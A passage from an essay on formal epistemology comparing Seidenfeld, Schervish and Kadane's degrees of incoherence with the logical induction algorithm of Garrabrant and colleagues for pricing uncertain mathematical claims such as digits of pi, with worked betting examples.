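A small example shows why the faulty prior stops mattering. Someone considers two candidates for pi, the right value and 3.2, and prices them at 0.10 and 0.50. Her neutral rate is 0.90, because the Gambler can pay 0.10 for a ticket that is certain to pay 1. She draws random points in a circle and counts how many fall in the inscribed square. Each point has a 2/π chance of landing in the square, which is 0.6366 for the right value and 0.625 for 3.2. Each point inside multiplies the odds on the right value by 0.6366/0.625, or 1.019, and each point outside multiplies them by 0.3634/0.375,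 or 0.969.

Almost 64% of the points fall inside, so the increases in the odds outweigh the decreases in the long run. After 24,000 points, the odds have grown at least a thousandfold in about half of all runs. A thousandfold increase turns the starting odds of 1 to 5 into 200 to 1, which gives the right value a probability of 0.995 and brings the neutral rate down to 0.005. Her starting prices didn't add up to 1, but only their ratio affected the result, and the data would have outweighed any other ratio too. By the theorem, the rate eventually vanishes, but it need not fall at every step, and in about 3 runs in 100 the odds will have moved towards 3.2 after 24,000 points.

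The same reasoning applies to the Stooge's experiment. The person can now draw the points herself, knowing that the region is the square and that θ is 2/π. This knowledge makes her uniform prior over θ incoherent, but her arithmetic is the same as the Statistician's and gives the same 0.999 for the sixth decimal. She no longer needs to keep any information from herself, so there is no conflict with Total Evidence, but she is openly incoherent along the way. The calculation is also as slow as before, and the theorem covers only learning that comes with likelihoods.

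She also can't measure her own progress while using the method, because her neutral rate for the digit is |c − p|, which she can't calculate without knowing the digit. The theorem still gives her a reason to trust the method.

### Is a lower rate worth having?

Some critics accept that incoherence comes in degrees but dispute how to measure it. The neutral rate depends only on the worst bets. If someone prices both heads and tails at 0.6, the Gambler can win 0.2 on two tickets, so the neutral rate is 0.2/2, or 0.1. If they make the same mistake about a second coin, the Gambler can win 0.4 on four tickets, so the rate is still 0.1. Correcting one of the two mistakes would therefore not change the rate.

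Julia Staffel prefers to cap each stake at 1 and measure the largest sure loss. This gives 0.2 for one coin and 0.4 for two. De Bona and Staffel explain that the result always equals the smallest total change that would make the prices coherent, so a measure based on bets and one based on distance agree. The cap also keeps the pseudo-expectation from increasing the measured incoherence in the earlier example. With three prices of 0.2, the largest sure loss is 0.4 both before and after the Bookie prices "the second or the third" at 0.4. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane could adopt this version without giving up much, because their general conditions for combining deposits allow them to use the largest deposit instead of the sum.

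In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Jason Konek agrees that being open to a Dutch book is a defect, but denies that the degree of resistance to Dutch books measures how well a person's probabilities guide action. His example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but gives both heads and tails a probability of 0.2. Joshua's neutral rate is 0.6/2, or 0.3. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the rate falls steadily as he moves towards them. Suppose he must choose between an option F, worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and an option G, worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails. With a probability of 0.2 for heads he picks G, which is worth 4.6 on average given the real chances. Once his probability for heads passes 1/3, he switches to F, which is worth only 3.8, so he chooses worse despite being more coherent. He should instead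 keep 0.2 for heads and raise tails to 0.8, which would make him just as coherent as moving to 0.5 and 0.5.

This is close to Garber's complaint that the advice to become more coherent doesn't specify which correction to make. The rate doesn't identify one either, since it is 0 for every coherent set of prices. But a single mathematical claim has only one coherent price, its truth value, so any reduction in the neutral rate moves the person's price closer to it. A decision based on the person's price can then change from wrong to right, but not from right to wrong. With several claims, a lower neutral rate doesn't guarantee this. If two claims are both true and someone moves from prices of 0.10 and 0.90 to 0.20 and 0.30, the neutral rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80, even though the second price is now much further from the truth.

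Another defence of reducing incoherence is based on accuracy instead of money. The *Brier score* measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between a person's probabilities and the truth, counting true claims as 1 and false ones as 0. Joshua's score is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, whichever way the coin lands. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.50 either way. The guaranteed improvement of 0.18 equals the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities, and this kind of agreement holds generally if one measures the distance to the nearest coherent set. So, in a sense, a person's degree of incoherence is the amount of accuracy they could certainly have gained. Konek accepts this part of Staffel's case and proposes using similar scores to measure how well probabilities guide action.

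The guarantee has no practical use for a digit of pi. The nearest coherent price is the truth value, so advising someone to move towards it amounts to telling them to find out the digit.

Picking the price with the lowest expected rate instead would reward exaggeration. Suppose someone is 60% confident that the sixth decimal is 2. If she posts 0.60, her neutral rate is 0.40 if she is right and 0.60 if she is wrong, so she expects 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.60, or 0.48. If she posts 1, the rate is 0 if she is right and 1 if she is wrong, so she expects only 0.40 and does best by claiming certainty. If the rates were squared, she would expect 0.24 from posting 0.60 and 0.40 from posting 1, so she would no longer gain by exaggerating. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane don't propose to use the rate as a score of this kind. They ask the Bookie to avoid new prices that raise it and to learn from data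 by Bayes' rule, and she can do both without calculating an expected rate.

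## How logical induction handles the same task

Reducing incoherence by Bayes' rule requires data with known likelihoods, such as random points in a circle, and most mathematical evidence isn't like that. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Under the standard theory, learning this theorem can't change any probability, even though it seems to support the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by only 2.

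The example comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They present an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities as it computes. They cite Savage, Hacking and Garber, and they also start from de Finetti's bets, but they do not cite the 2012 paper by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane.

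### Shares, theorems and traders

The algorithm plays the Bookie. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the algorithm posts prices at which it has to buy and sell shares.

It also receives theorems from a slow *deductive process*, which adds to a finite list of proved sentences each day. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole numbers. The prices should become sensible well before the proofs arrive.

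The Gamblers are computer programs called *traders*. Each day a trader produces a formula that sets how many shares of each sentence it buys or sells, given the prices so far. It must do this in *polynomial time*, meaning that its computing time on day n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n<sup>10</sup>. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. If the prices are 0.40 and 0.45, it buys 0.05 shares of the cheaper one and sells 0.05 shares of the other. It profits from the difference whatever the sentence is about.

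### What counts as exploiting the market

Traders hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved yet, so the value of their holdings is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate it in every *plausible world*. A plausible world makes each sentence true or false in a way that respects "not", "and" and "or" and agrees with everything proved so far. These worlds resemble Garber's states, except that new theorems keep eliminating some of them.

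A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days and all plausible worlds, the possible losses on its holdings are bounded but the possible gains are not. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, then on day 9 the trader's nine shares are still worthless in some plausible world, for a loss of $4.50. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000, so it exploits the market.

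The lower limit excludes traders who make their profits by taking ever larger risks, for example by buying and reselling 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000. Because there is no upper limit, a single win, however large, doesn't count as exploitation. A logical inductor can therefore price "the sixth decimal of pi is 2" at 0.30 today, or for the next million days, even though this allows a Dutch book. One can replace its prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, and it will still be a logical inductor. Unlike a person who follows Garber's scheme, it can also price Peirce's law below 1 for a while, although the law is true in every plausible world from the first day.

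### How the algorithm finds its prices

On day n, the algorithm goes through three steps:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could make a copy lose more than its budget.
2. It merges all the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup>. With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
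3. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars that day, in any world.

To see why the third step always succeeds, suppose the large trader orders 10 × (0.40 − p) shares of a sentence at price p. It buys one share at 0.30 and sells one at 0.50. At 0.40 it doesn't trade, so it can't gain anything. With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Consider a rule that raises each price if the trader buys and lowers it if the trader sells, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At these prices, the trader can only buy at 1 or sell at 0, and neither can make a profit. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

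The large trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, which never exceeds $1. If any trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The large trader would receive a fixed share of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the others, so its own gains would be unlimited. Since its gains never exceed $1, no trader exploits the market.

Brouwer's theorem requires the trader's orders to change gradually with the prices. Without this condition, a sentence like "today's price of this sentence is below 0.50" would have no stable price. It is worth $1 if its price is below 0.50 and nothing otherwise, so a trader who could switch abruptly would buy at any price below 0.50 and sell at any other price. If traders have to switch gradually, they stop trading at some price, and for a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, that price approaches 0.50.

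### Betting on distant digits of pi

Suppose the algorithm always sets a price of $0.15 for a share that pays $1 if a given digit of pi is 7. A trader who sells one share on each of 1,000 digits receives $150. About 100 of the digits turn out to be 7, so the trader pays out about $100 and keeps about $50. With more digits, this gain grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at $0.15. A buyer could exploit a price of $0.05 in the same way, so the price has to approach $0.10.

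This argument works only for digits that the traders can't calculate. A program can find the nth decimal of pi in polynomial time, so if the sentence for day n is about the nth decimal, its price approaches 0 or 1 instead. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the decimal in position Ack(n, n). The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so quickly that Ack(4, 4) already has too many digits to write out, but a sentence about that decimal is short.

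They also have to assume that these digits look random to efficient traders. This means that if a polynomial-time program selects infinitely many of the digits, even by using the market's prices, one-tenth of the selected digits must be 7s in the long run. If an efficient rule selected a larger share of 7s, traders would use it and the prices would adjust.

A trader also has to limit its risk. If it sold all 1,000 shares before the deductive process had settled any of the digits, there would be a plausible world in which every digit was 7 and the trader lost $850. The trader in the proof therefore never has more than one share outstanding, and waits for the result before betting again. The wait for an Ackermann digit is extremely long, but the definition of exploitation sets no time limit.

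Traders also enforce relations between sentences. If the prices for the ten possible values of a digit add up to 1.20, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and pay out $1, so the sum has to approach 1. The same reasoning applies to a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, even if there is no general proof that it does. Running the program on n proves the claim for that n, but this may take far longer than n days. A logical inductor still learns to price "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" close to 1 by day n, and the prices of the three separate outputs add up to about 1. "Logical Induction" compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. This kind of learning requires a long series of similar claims whose truth is eventually determined, but it doesn't require likelihoods.

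### Two weaker versions of the Dutch book test

Both proposals weaken de Finetti's test, which condemns any sure loss to any opponent.

| | Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane | Garrabrant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who bets against the prices | A Gambler who may know every mathematical fact | Programs that run in polynomial time |
| What counts against the prices | A sure loss, in proportion to the stakes | Unlimited gains at limited risk |
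| What the test judges | A single list of prices | An infinite sequence of lists |
| How prices improve | Bayes' rule, given likelihoods | Trading, given a supply of theorems |

The two approaches differ most on a digit of pi that nobody can predict. A logical inductor learns to price each of the ten possible values at about 0.10, which is also the common-sense price. But whichever digit is right, a Gambler who knows it can buy the winning ticket for 0.10 and gain 0.90, so the neutral rate of these prices is 0.9. If the Bookie prices all ten tickets at 0.50, the Gambler can gain only 0.50 on any ticket, and the neutral rate falls to 0.5. By this measure the second list is better, even though someone who knows nothing about pi could sell the Bookie all ten tickets for $5 and pay out only $1.

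The neutral rate doesn't favour an even spread over a wild guess either. For any ten prices that add up to 1, it equals 1 minus the price of the correct digit. If all ten digits are equally likely to be correct, this averages 0.9, whether the Bookie prices every digit at 0.10 or one digit at 1 and the rest at 0. A market that made such a guess every day would not be a logical inductor, because a trader could keep selling the favoured ticket for $1, gaining $1 nine times out of ten and otherwise breaking even.

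Seidenfeld and colleagues don't ask the Bookie to choose prices by minimising the rate, so she can post 0.10 ten times. But logical induction gives her a reason to prefer these prices to 0.50, and their measure doesn't.

The 2012 proposal is better for judging how good someone's prices are today. Its neutral rate has a definite value for any list of prices, even if the person doesn't know enough to calculate it. A person's prices up to now can't pass or fail the test for logical induction, because whether a market is a logical inductor doesn't depend on any finite part of its history.

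The two also differ over claims that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a claim converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Such a price is sensible for a reasoner who learns only from proofs. But if the claim is true or false of the ordinary whole numbers, and so counts as a constant, its neutral rate never falls to 0.

### The cost of thinking

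A forum post on decision theory, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, criticizes Bayesian theory for not telling people with inconsistent beliefs how to repair them. The 2012 proposal only partly answers this criticism. It gives a procedure for learning from random samples but none for revising a price in light of a related theorem, a failed proof or a suspected pattern, and most mathematical reasoning consists of such steps. Logical induction has a procedure for all of these, but nobody could carry it out in practice.

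In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list several drawbacks of their own method, logical induction. It uses its resources inefficiently, its guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit, it doesn't decide what to think about, and its way of updating probabilities is not very transparent. It also doesn't fully solve Garber's problem of old evidence. It gets better at finding patterns in what it has already seen, but it finds new theories only by working through every efficient method of detecting patterns.

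A faster computer would not remove the problem with the guarantees. The price of every provable sentence approaches 1, but no algorithm can calculate in advance how long this will take. If one could, it could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is too low after the calculated time. One of the two would eventually happen, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no algorithm can decide provability for axioms as strong as Peano's.

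The most important omission for Savage's bettor is a way to direct the algorithm toward the digit that the prize depends on. The algorithm adds traders in a fixed order, whether or not they have anything to do with that digit. Garrabrant and colleagues list among their aims Savage's request for a theory that includes the cost of thinking, but acknowledge that they don't meet it. They suggest that a separate program could decide what to compute and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which mathematical facts are related, but they call this idea purely speculative.

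Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane end their 2012 paper with a question about the same gap. They ask whether a mathematician can use search rules to decide how to divide their time between looking for a proof of a conjecture and looking for a counterexample. The statistician Morris DeGroot studied such rules for finding an object hidden in one of several places, when each search has a cost and may miss the object even in the right place.

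The standard rule for such searches is to look next wherever the chance of success per unit of effort is highest. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture a probability of 0.8. If it is true, a week's work has a 2% chance of producing a proof. If it is false, a week's work has a 10% chance of producing a counterexample. The first week's chance of success is then 1.6% (0.8 × 0.02) for a proof and 2% (0.2 × 0.10) for a counterexample, so the mathematician should start by looking for a counterexample, even though the conjecture is probably true. Each failed week of looking makes it less likely that a counterexample exists. After three such weeks, a proof becomes the better prospect, and after five failed weeks on the proof, a counterexample does again.

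Coherence rules out a probability of 0.8 for a conjecture. The 2012 proposal permits it, and a logical inductor could in principle supply it. But the rule also needs the two weekly chances of success, which are likelihoods of a kind mathematicians rarely have. It assumes that these chances stay the same from week to week and that a failed week reveals nothing else. In practice, a failed proof often shows where a counterexample might be, and a failed search for a counterexample can suggest why the conjecture is true.
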